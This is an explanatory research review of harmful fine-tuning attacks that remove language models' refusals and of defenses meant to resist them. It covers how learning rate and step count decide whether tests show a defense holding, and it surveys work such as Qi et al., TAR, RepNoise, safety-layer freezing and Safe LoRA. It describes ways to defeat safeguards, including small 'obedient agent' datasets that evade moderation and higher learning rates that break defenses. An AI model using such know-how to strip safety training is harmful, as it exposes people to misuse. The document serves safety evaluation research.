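# How learning rate and training length affect tests of defenses that preserve safety during fine-tuning

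## What fine-tuning does to a model's refusals, and what defenses promise

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one task or give it a particular style. A company might fine-tune a general chatbot to summarize contracts or answer customers' questions. A known side effect is that a model that used to refuse requests for help with malware or fraud may start to comply. Researchers have proposed many defenses, which are meant to preserve a model's safety behavior through later fine-tuning. Whether a defense appears to work depends a good deal on how many changes the testers make to the model during fine-tuning and how large each change is.

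### Safety training and refusal

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict text from a large body of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but not a consistent tendency to refuse requests, which developers add afterwards. They use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it on people's judgments of which answers are better. Researchers call the result safety alignment.

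A model's refusals depend on the same weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) as its grammar and arithmetic, so any process that changes the weights can change the refusals too. There is also evidence that safety training is fairly shallow. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work suggesting that safety mechanisms sit in a small proportion of the weights and displace harmful abilities without removing them. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly describes fine-tuning as often adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. If that is right, undoing safety training should take much less work than the original training did.

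### Fine-tuning, one step at a time

Fine-tuning repeats one small operation. The training software takes a handful of examples, the batch, and measures how badly the model predicts the desired answers. That measure is the loss. The software then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, write the basic rule as

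w′ = w − ηg

where w stands for the current weights, g for the gradient and w′ for the new weights. The remaining symbol, η, is the learning rate, the number that scales each update. Typical values are tiny, between about 0.00001 and 0.0001, which papers write as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. One update is a step, and one full pass through the training data is an epoch.

In one run from *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), for example, the training set had 9,000 examples and the batch size was 8, so one epoch took 9,000 ÷ 8 = 1,125 steps and the full three epochs took 3,375. The learning rate rose from zero during the first 337 steps, a phase called warmup, and then declined along a cosine curve. This pattern of change is called the schedule. A single learning rate quoted for such a run is normally the peak.

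Epochs are a poor unit for comparing runs because the number of steps in an epoch depends on the dataset size and batch size. With a batch size of 128, the same three epochs would have taken just over 200 steps. With ten examples and a batch size of ten, an epoch is one step.

Many of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to reduce the computing resources fine-tuning needs. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W, trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W. B starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged. On the largest GPT-3 model, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. A constant, α, scales the product, and Hu and colleagues note that with the common optimizer Adam, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. Two LoRA runs with the same stated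 learning rate can therefore change the model by different amounts if they use different values of α.

### The 2023 discovery

Several groups reported in 2023 that fine-tuning removes refusals. Later work relies most on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They gave 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after fine-tuning each model. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate below is the share of answers that received the worst grade.

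| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

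The attack in the first row attracted the most attention. Training on its ten examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service and took only five steps for Llama. The examples in the third row contained nothing toxic. They trained the model to adopt a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent, and none of the moderation tools Qi and colleagues tried flagged them.

For most users the last two rows matter more. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and a developer could train on either without intending harm. The damage to safety was smaller than with harmful data, but it appeared in every combination of model and dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier training (catastrophic forgetting), or that training it to be helpful may conflict with its tendency to refuse.

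In these experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on the obedient-agent data reached a harmfulness rate of 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Testing only after three epochs would have made the attack look weak. With 100 openly harmful examples, the number of epochs made little difference, so the effect of training length depends on the data.

### Defenses before, during and after fine-tuning

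Huang and colleagues, in presenting Booster, sort the defenses by when they act, and list more than thirty.

The first family of defenses changes the model before anyone fine-tunes it. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) trains the model to keep refusing while an algorithm disturbs its internal activations in the most damaging way it can find, up to a fixed size. RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, pushes the activations that harmful text produces toward random noise, so that later training has less to recover. Booster simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and penalizes the model according to how much that step improves its fit to harmful answers. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, which simulates longer attacks and adjusts the starting weights so that the attacks fail.

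Each of these methods needs some assumption about the fine-tuning to come. Booster's is easy to see in its training objective, which the developer minimizes:

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ]

Here f is the loss on refusals and h is the loss on harmful answers. The bracketed term is the drop in h after a simulated step of length α (unrelated to LoRA's α) along the harmful gradient, and λ is the weight on that drop. The developer has to choose α without knowing the learning rate or number of steps the fine-tuner will later use.

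A second family of defenses works during fine-tuning. The simplest version mixes refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safe examples to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above its rate before fine-tuning. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training on refusals and training on the user's data, with a penalty for moving away from the weights at the last switch. LDIFS penalizes drift in the model's internal features. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to stop image models from forgetting visual concepts, and safety researchers later adopted it. Freezing methods fix the layers or individual weights that seem to carry safety behavior and train the rest. Constrained updates let the weights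 change but limit the result. For example, Constrain-SFT keeps the probabilities of an answer's first few words close to those of the original model.

The third family of defenses repairs the model after fine-tuning. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base version as the direction of safety. It projects the LoRA update onto that direction in the layers where the update and the direction agree least. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) scores every weight by its importance for harmful text and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, by default a fifth of the total.

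The first family of defenses attracts interest partly because a developer does the work only once, whereas the others add work to every fine-tuning job. The others also need the cooperation of whoever runs the job.

### Two measurements, neither enough alone

Tests of these methods usually measure harm by giving the fine-tuned model a set of harmful requests and grading its answers, but grading methods vary between papers. Huang and colleagues, testing Antidote, report the percentage of answers that a moderation model flags as unsafe. Zloczower and colleagues grade each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it is to the person asking, then report the average. A harmfulness score of 0.4 in one paper and 40% in another are therefore different quantities, and scores can be reliably compared only within a study.

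A model can score low on harmfulness simply because it can't do much. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could make a model highly resistant to tampering by overwriting its weights with noise, but the model would then be useless. A milder version of this problem appears in the Antidote experiments, where Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models to label the sentiment of film reviews, with harmful examples making up a fifth of the data. With 1,000 training examples, the defense Lisa had a harmfulness score of 52.4%, against 76.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the Lisa model labeled only 33.7% of the reviews correctly, on a task with two possible labels, while the ordinary one labeled 94.7% correctly. With 5,000 examples, the Lisa model learned the task, reaching 93.2% accuracy, and its advantage in harmfulness shrank from 24.5 points to 11.2. Much of the earlier advantage may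 have come from the model having learned little of anything.

Tests therefore also measure task accuracy, which is performance on whatever the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Task accuracy alone can hide a loss of safety. When Huang and colleagues replaced 5% of the sentiment data with harmful examples and used no defense, the harmfulness score rose from 52.3% to 76.7%, while task accuracy barely moved, from 95.9% to 95.2%. They had seen the same pattern in their work on Vaccine and concluded that accuracy on the user's task cannot reveal such an attack.

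When an attacker trains a model only on harmful data, there is no ordinary task to test it on. Testers instead measure its general capability, for example with multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer write a coherent paragraph is of little use to the attacker.

Rosati and colleagues turn these concerns into four conditions for a successful defense. Resistance means that an attacker should need as many training steps as possible to push harmfulness past a chosen threshold. Stability means that the defended model is about as capable as before. Generalization means that the protection extends to harmful examples the defender never used. Trainability means that the model can learn harmless tasks about as well as an undefended one, in about the same number of steps. Resistance and trainability both depend on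 training length, so a test that stops at one arbitrary point cannot fully check either.

### Who chooses the settings

Most of these papers assume a commercial arrangement in which a provider such as OpenAI keeps the weights and trains the model on data the customer uploads. The provider can use a defense from any of the three families and can also cap the learning rate. In 2023, Qi and colleagues could adjust only the number of epochs when they used OpenAI's service. But a provider has reason not to be too cautious, since customers are paying for a model that learns their task. In a policy brief on the 2023 findings, Stanford HAI (2024) warned that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, even though customers have no access to the weights.

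Someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it for honest purposes chooses the settings, often starting from an official recipe, and tunes them for task accuracy. This person might gladly adopt a defense that has few drawbacks. The danger is that nobody checks afterwards whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Qi and colleagues give the example of a tutoring chatbot for high-school students whose maker trusts the original safety training and never tests whether it survived.

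An attacker with the weights controls all of the fine-tuning, including the data, the learning rate, the schedule and when to stop. The attacker can leave out any defense that acts during or after fine-tuning, so only changes made to the model before release can protect it. Zloczower and colleagues stress that the defender commits first and the attacker sets the training budget afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues assume some limit on the attacker's computing power, and give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example. They reason that anyone able to spend a large fraction of the cost of pre-training could build an unprotected model from scratch.

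A test that suits the provider's situation may therefore be much too mild for the attacker's. A low enough learning rate or a short enough run leaves any model close to where it began, with its refusals intact, so mild training can be mistaken for a working defense. The basic way to separate the two effects is to fine-tune the same model without the defense, using identical settings. Even that comparison holds only for the settings used, and Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that four well-known defenses weakened at higher learning rates or over more epochs.

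## Why learning rate and training length decide how far a model moves

Raising the learning rate or training for longer lets the weights move farther from their released values. Many defenses work only while the weights stay close to those values, so a test result can depend on whether fine-tuning moved them far enough away. For Adam, the optimizer used in most of these experiments, a short calculation gives a rough upper limit on the distance.

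### One step of Adam

Under the basic rule, w′ = w − ηg, a large gradient produces a large step. Adam removes most of that dependence. For every weight it keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and another of their squares, v. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) writes the procedure at step t as

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much weight the averages give to older values, the hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

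At the first step, the corrected averages are g and g², so the fraction is +1 or −1 and the weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate, however steep the loss is. Later, the fraction stays near ±1 for a weight whose gradients keep pointing the same way and shrinks toward zero when their directions vary. In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) conclude that the learning rate approximately bounds each step. They suggest that someone who knows roughly how far away a good solution lies can use this bound to pick a rate that reaches it in the available number of steps.

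If a weight's gradient has been zero at every earlier step and then becomes nonzero, Kingma and Ba's bound on the step rises to (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate, or about 3.2 times with their default constants. Most steps are much smaller than the bound. *AdaMuon* (2025) uses an empirical figure of about 0.2 times the learning rate for a typical Adam update. Averaging purely random gradients with β₁ = 0.9 would give a similar figure, about 0.23.

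Multiplying every gradient by 100 doesn't change Adam's update, because the factor cancels between m̂ and √v̂. Some defenses try to weaken the gradients from harmful examples. If a defense made those gradients uniformly smaller, it would slow down someone using plain gradient descent but have almost no effect on someone using Adam.

The bound is also specific to the optimizer. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) calculates that Muon's learning rate must be √max(m, n) times Adam's to change the entries of an m × n matrix by the same typical amount. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, the factor is 64.

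### Adding up a whole run

If no step moves a weight by more than about ηₜ, then a whole run can't move it by more than about the sum of the learning rates:

|w_final − w_start| ≲ η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T

The three-epoch run from Zloczower and colleagues makes a convenient example. Its warmup and its cosine decay to zero both average about half the peak learning rate, so the sum over all the steps is roughly 3,375 ÷ 2, or 1,690 times the peak. They ran the attack at three peak rates, which gives limits of 0.017 at 10⁻⁵, 0.05 at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.17 at 10⁻⁴. (They used AdamW, a variant of Adam that can also shrink the weights slightly at each step, but they switched the shrinkage off.)

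The three epochs contribute very unequally:

| Epoch | Steps | Share of the summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,125 | 54% |
| 2 | 1,126–2,250 | 39% |
| 3 | 2,251–3,375 | 7% |

Continuing this run from one epoch to three therefore less than doubles the possible distance. Stopping it after the first epoch also differs from planning a one-epoch run. The learning rates in the first epoch of this run sum to about 910 times the peak, while those in a one-epoch run with the same peak and a proportionally shorter warmup would sum to about 560 times the peak.

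The sum is an upper limit, and a weight rarely gets near it because many steps cancel. If the gradient for a weight were pure noise, the weight would wander at random, and its typical distance from the start would be the square root of the summed squares of the learning rates, which for this schedule is only about 35 times the peak. Real weights should mostly move between 35 and 1,690 times the peak. In both extreme cases, the distance is proportional to the learning rate, so a tenfold higher rate means ten times the distance. Doubling the number of steps doubles the upper limit but increases the random wandering by only about 41%. This is one reason to expect a change in learning rate to matter more than the same proportional change in training length.

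### Why LoRA rates need their own scale

Zloczower and colleagues trained with LoRA, so the limits above apply to the entries of the two small matrices, A and B. What matters for the model's behavior is the change in the full weight matrix, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, write as

ΔW = (α/r)BA

where r is the rank, the number of columns in B, and α is the scaling constant. Let S be the summed learning rate and a the largest starting value in A. B starts at zero, so its entries can reach about S and those of A about a + S. Each entry of BA adds up r products, which limits an entry of ΔW to roughly αS(a + S). A tenfold higher learning rate then raises the limit by somewhere between ten and a hundred times, depending on how large S is compared with a.

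A learning rate that suits LoRA is usually too high for full fine-tuning, which trains every weight directly. Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide from an AI company that offers fine-tuning, says the best rate for LoRA is typically about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and warns that people often forget to change it when they switch. Wang and colleagues used the same ratio, with 5 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning. A tester who used a full fine-tuning rate for LoRA would be running a weak attack.

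The ratio isn't fixed. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that updates to A have more effect as B grows, so the effective learning rate rises during a run. Its preliminary evidence suggests a ratio nearer fifteen for runs under about 100 steps. It also argues that dividing by r makes the best rate nearly independent of rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that, depending on the starting values and scaling constant, the best rate can stay nearly the same across ranks or fall in inverse proportion to rank.

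### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model's weights can move before it stops refusing harmful requests. They added random noise to the weights of four open chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They picked a random direction d, scaled it in each layer to match the size of that layer's weights, and tested the model at w + ad for a range of values of a, where w is the model's original weights. At a = 0.1, the noise was a tenth the size of the weights. For each value of a, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no stock refusal phrase.

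The models kept refusing at about their original rate until the noise added to their weights reached a certain size, and then refusals dropped almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues call the flat region around the original weights the safety basin. All four models had one, though its width and depth varied. General ability, by contrast, peaked at the original weights and declined gradually. The models still wrote fluently where they had stopped refusing, so the loss of refusals was not just a result of the noise breaking them.

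Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples for five epochs and saved the weights after each one. Along the line from the first weights to the last, each epoch moved the model farther from its starting point, and the model ended outside the basin. When they added 100 safe examples and trained for ten epochs, the model stayed inside the basin. Twice as many epochs did less damage, so the outcome depends on the direction the model moves as well as the distance.

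That also limits what we can learn about fine-tuning from the random-noise experiments. Peng and colleagues point out that a random direction in a space of billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the path that training takes, so the basin might be much narrower along that path. They propose using the average safety margin over random directions to predict how well a model will withstand fine-tuning. Llama-2 had a better margin than Vicuna (85.3 against 73.3) and was slightly safer after training on ten harmful examples, complying with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests against Vicuna's 89.2%. But both models were thoroughly compromised, and a comparison of only two models is weak evidence that the margin predicts robustness.

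If the edge is as sharp along training paths as it is in random directions, tests at a single setting are unreliable. A defense that reduced the distance the model moves by 10% could look perfect at a learning rate where the defended model stops just inside the edge, and useless at a slightly higher one.

### Drift toward unsafe weights

Wang and colleagues measured how far models move along directions that matter for safety. They fine-tuned models on 3,000 unsafe examples and used the resulting change in weights as a "danger" direction. Moving the original weights in that direction made the models steadily less safe, which is some evidence that the direction affects behavior and isn't merely correlated with it. They built a "safety" direction similarly, by training on people's preferences for safer answers.

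Next they fine-tuned the original models with LoRA on harmless data and measured how far each model had moved along each direction throughout training. In the main example, they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions from Dolly at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Its movement along the danger direction grew steadily, while its movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. A separate model scored the safety of its answers, where higher is safer. As movement along the danger direction went from 0 to 6, the score fell only from about 5 to 4. That movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

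This looks like a model crossing the edge of a basin, as Wang and colleagues interpret it. But while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed two phases on Dolly, it declined more evenly on Alpaca, so the edge may be gradual for some combinations of model and data.

They also varied the amount of Alpaca data from 3,000 to 50,000 examples. With ten epochs and a batch size of eight, this raised the number of steps from 3,750 to 62,500, almost 17 times as many. The final drift along one danger direction rose only from about 8 to about 12, or 1.5 times, so the summed learning rate evidently overstates how far very long runs move a model, at least along this direction. That increase was still enough to matter, as the final safety score was 3.8 with the least data and −0.3 with the most.

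The learning rate also had a large effect. Wang and colleagues selected the 1,000 Dolly examples that their method rated most dangerous and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them at two learning rates, without a defense in either run. The model gave harmful answers to 71.3% of test requests at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 13.9% at 10⁻⁵.

### Four assumptions about the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues argue that defenses built before release share the weakness of preparing for only a limited amount of change. They find that the training objectives of fifteen defenses follow four templates. In the formulas below, A(w) is the ordinary alignment loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and performs well on harmless ones. C(w) is the loss on harmless tasks alone, and h(w) is the loss on harmful answers. Greek letters other than δ are weights the developer chooses.

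**Bounded perturbation.** The developer trains the model to stay aligned under the worst disturbance δ from some permitted set Δ:

max over δ in Δ of A(w + δ) + λC(w)

Vaccine and T-Vaccine, a version limited to selected layers, perturb activations, while VAA and SAM-unlearning perturb weights. LoX has a similar aim but needs no extra training. It extends the main changes that safety training made, in the hope of moving the model to a flatter region. All of these methods prepare the model for perturbations up to a certain size. For the methods that perturb weights, a high learning rate or a long run can move the model farther than that. Vaccine's limit applies to activations, so it does not directly give a safe number of steps.

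**Removal of harmful information.** Here the objective raises the loss on harmful answers and adds a term, R, that strips useful structure from the activations that harmful text produces:

A(w) − βh(w) + γR(w)

RepNoise and the first stage of KT-IPA work this way. Their assumption is more about the model's features than about how far the model moves. R acts on the activations that exist when the developer applies the defense, and later training can build useful ones again.

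**Short simulated attack.** The developer simulates some harmful fine-tuning, which takes the weights from w to w′, and penalizes an undesirable result there:

A(w) + λR(w′)

Booster, Antibody and CTRAP simulate a single step of the attack, while MLAC and TAR simulate several. Most of them are designed to make the attack fail, but CTRAP is designed to make the attacked model useless even for harmless tasks. In either case, the training shapes the model's behavior along a simulated path of one or several steps, whereas the real run in the example above took 3,375.

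**Trained coupling.** The last template ties progress on harmful data to damage elsewhere:

A(w) + K(w)

SEAM's coupling term trains the gradients for harmful and harmless data to point in opposite directions, so a step that improves harmful answers should make ordinary ones worse. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that removing this behavior should also damage its ability to follow instructions. Neither method explicitly specifies how far the weights can move, or for how many steps, while the defense still holds. But the developer establishes the link between harmful gains and ordinary losses at the released weights, and gradients change as the weights move, so the link may weaken with distance.

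The categories overlap. AntiDote trains against artificially generated LoRA updates, and Zloczower and colleagues list it under bounded perturbations in their tables but discuss it as a simulated attack in the text. KT-IPA belongs to two categories. The exact sorting matters less than the fact that no defense of this kind can keep enforcing its objective once someone else has the weights.

The formulas give no guarantee of protection beyond what the developer prepared for, but they don't prove that the protection will fail there. A model trained against one simulated step might still resist thousands. Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defenses, and harmfulness increased in all 72 defended runs. However, none of the six came from the information-removal template, and each run used a single random seed. The researchers recorded harmfulness and capability but not how far the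 weights had moved, so the claim that the models left a protected region is still an interpretation of the results.

### Slowing down training, and the limits of doing so

A different way to think about these defenses is to ask how many steps they add. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, treat resistance to fine-tuning as a problem of convergence rate, meaning how quickly training reaches a good solution. Rosati was also the lead author of the RepNoise work. For the fastest standard method that uses only gradients, on a smooth, bowl-shaped loss surface, they give the number of steps k as

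k ≥ √(2LD²/ε) − 1

D is the distance from the released weights to the solution, and ε is how far above the minimum loss the attacker is willing to stop. L measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. Large steps overshoot on a sharply curved surface, so the largest sensible learning rate for ordinary gradient descent is about 1/L. When L is larger, the attacker has to take smaller steps and needs more of them. Curvature also matters for defenses that shield chosen weight directions, because a gradient that initially points away from those directions can turn toward them.

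The formula assumes the best possible learning rate and a bowl-shaped loss, which real language models don't have. It also doesn't describe Adam. For Adam, the earlier bound gives a cruder rule that a run at constant learning rate η needs at least about d/η steps to move a weight a distance d. Under both the formula and this rule, readers can infer little from the number of steps unless they also know the learning rate.

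Rosati and colleagues trained models on hazardous biology, including some that developers had treated to resist learning it, and counted the steps until each scored above 60% on a multiple-choice test. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, ordinary Llama-3.1-8B took 93 steps on average, while the versions protected by RepNoise and TAR had not reached that score when the experiment ended at 510 steps. At 10⁻⁵, the ordinary model took 20 steps, RepNoise 30 and TAR 66. Someone who tested only the lower rate could have reported that both defenses held.

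For TAR, the summed learning rate explains part of the pattern. Multiplying the rate by the number of steps gives between 0.0006 and 0.0007 at rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁶, 510 steps come to only 0.0005, so the test stopped before the model could move as far. The shorter distance can't be the full explanation, because the score had risen only from 29.0% to 30.7%. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn at all at rates below about 10⁻⁶. Raising the rate from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ brought no further speedup.

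Under the theory, a defender can slow an attacker in three ways. The first is to leave the model at a point training can't escape, but such points seem to be rare in large networks and very hard to find. The second is to increase the distance to a harmful solution. Rosati and colleagues consider this unpromising because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks, and earlier attempts to move it away have not worked. The third is to make the loss surface far more sharply curved. Their method, SpecDef, does this by rewriting some of the model's weight matrices while keeping its answers the same. When SpecDef was applied strongly enough, training wrecked the model at every learning rate they tried, which they count as a successful defense. At lower strengths, it could instead make training with Adam faster.

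Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the defense can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the resources needed grow only in proportion to the added size. Under standard assumptions about the network, the proof covers a broad class of methods that work by controlling the speed of convergence. They therefore distinguish safety, which means preventing accidents by people who aren't trying to defeat the defense, from security against people who are. They think raising curvature could help with safety but rule it out as a guarantee of security. SpecDef has a serious drawback even for preventing accidents, because it blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning. A developer who released a model protected this way would lose most of the benefit of letting people fine-tune it.

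## Protecting chosen layers or directions in the weights

Some defenses aim to block only the changes that endanger refusals and leave the model free to learn everything else, which is a gentler approach than SpecDef's. Researchers look for the layers, individual weights or directions in the weights that seem to carry safety behavior. They then freeze these parts, penalize changes that might damage them, or remove those changes after training.

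All these methods assume that a defender who knows which weights refusals depend on also knows what to protect. Tests so far suggest that this is often true when fine-tuning changes the model only a little, but much less reliable for larger changes.

### Freezing safety layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, such as the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Li, Yao and colleagues found consecutive middle layers that let an aligned model distinguish malicious requests from ordinary ones. Their method, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), sets the gradients in those layers to zero and trains the rest. In Llama-2-7b-chat, it freezes layers 6 to 14, counting from zero.

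Li and colleagues tested SPPFT on ordinary instructions and on backdoor data, which trains a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, used openly harmful data instead. They fully fine-tuned four models on 100 harmful examples for three epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, with the published layers frozen. The models refused more than 92% of harmful requests before training and between 0% and 19% afterwards. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well.

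Lee and colleagues chose which layers to freeze by locating the damage from harmful fine-tuning. They took a model that had already been damaged this way and replaced its internal state at one layer with the original model's state on the same text. If refusals came back, the damage that mattered lay at or below that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B this pointed to a depth of about 15 to 17 layers, so they froze layers 0 to 17 and trained the rest with LoRA, using a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a batch size of four and three epochs.

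| Training data | Approximate steps | Refusals, nothing frozen | Refusals, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful examples | 6 | 0–5% | 91–96% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75 | 0% | 0–1% |
| 5 harmful, 95 ordinary | 75 | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15 harmful, 85 ordinary | 75 | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35 harmful, 65 ordinary | 75 | 0–2% | 0–4% |

The first two rows don't show whether freezing failed because of longer training or more harmful data, since the longer run also contained 20 times as many harmful examples. The third row helps to separate the two. With 75 steps and only five harmful examples, most refusals survived, and the model learned its ordinary task nearly as well as without freezing. Freezing therefore offers real protection to a company whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but someone who wants to remove the refusals can add more.

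After the failed runs, Lee and colleagues repeated the replacement test to locate the damage. The original model's state restored refusals from layer 15 upward when no layers were frozen, but only from layer 27 or 28 when layers 0 to 17 were frozen. With those layers frozen, training had stopped the model from refusing in a different way, through the unfrozen layers. As the researchers froze more layers, the total change in the weights fell to 55% of its unrestricted size, but the average change in each trainable matrix rose to 157%.

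Counting refusals makes the frozen models look somewhat less safe than they were. Lee and colleagues also used Llama Guard, a moderation model, to rate the answers. Across six models trained on 100 harmful examples, freezing raised the share of answers that were safe but contained no standard refusal phrase from 7% to 30%. One model responded to a request for a data-stealing program by repeating the request and adding that it was illegal and unethical. But Llama Guard still rated 89–92% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe.

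When every layer except the last was frozen, four of the six models still lost nearly all their refusals, while OLMo-2-7B kept 66–73% and OLMo-2-13B kept 90–96%. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that freezing layers will protect another.

### Freezing individual weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for safety at a much finer scale. They scored each entry w of each weight matrix, which they call a neuron, by

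importance = |w × ∂L/∂w|

where L is the loss on refusals of harmful requests. The score estimates how much that loss would change if the weight became zero. Wei and colleagues then excluded weights that also scored highly on ordinary instructions. Deleting 2.4% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-chat, chosen this way, raised the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse to 92%. Its average accuracy on six general tests fell only from 58% to 51%.

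These weights look like a promising target for a defense, but deleting them shows only that the model currently needs them to refuse. Freezing them helps only if fine-tuning can't remove refusals by changing other weights. Wei and colleagues checked this by freezing the weights most important for safety and fine-tuning on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model then failed to refuse.

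| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights more than halved the failures with 10 fine-tuning examples but barely reduced them with 100. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Their result is consistent with the relocation between layers that Lee and colleagues later measured.

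Wei and colleagues varied the number of examples and the share of frozen weights, but report no sweep over learning rate or epochs. They don't state either value, and refer instead to the 2023 setup of Qi, Zeng and colleagues. If they held the number of epochs fixed, the larger datasets also meant more steps, so we can't tell from the table whether the extra examples or the extra steps made the defense fail. Without the defense, harmfulness rates after training on harmless data were also surprisingly high. They were far above the 16.1% that Qi, Zeng and colleagues found after an epoch of Alpaca, though Wei and colleagues used a looser measure that counted every answer without a refusal phrase.

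A better way of choosing the weights might help. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) rank weights by multiplying the gradient of a safety score by an estimate of how much each weight is likely to vary. Adding noise to the top 1% of weights in Llama-3-8B raised the success rate of harmful requests from 15.3% to 59.1%. The same noise in weights chosen by earlier measures, including the one above, raised it to at most 37.6%. The researchers report that freezing the critical weights kept the loss of safety within 1% after 1,000 steps of instruction tuning. However, their measure is a first-order estimate calculated before fine-tuning, so it may become less accurate as the weights move farther from their starting values.

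### Projecting the update

Safe LoRA edits the update after training. For each weight matrix, let

V = W_chat − W_base

be the difference that Hsu and colleagues treat as the direction of safety. If D is the change that LoRA made to that matrix, the projection replaces it with CD, where

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This is the standard formula for projecting onto the column space of V. It keeps the part of a change that lies inside that space and removes the rest. The method keeps the original update D where the cosine of the angle between D and CD is above a threshold τ, and replaces it with CD otherwise.

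If V is square and invertible, its column space is the whole space, so the exact formula makes C the identity matrix and the projection removes nothing. Practical versions therefore use approximations. Lee and colleagues tested a Safe LoRA-style defense mainly with C = VVᵀ/σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value of V and measures how much V stretches its strongest direction. This version leaves changes along the strongest direction intact and shrinks those along weaker ones, so it works partly by making the whole update smaller.

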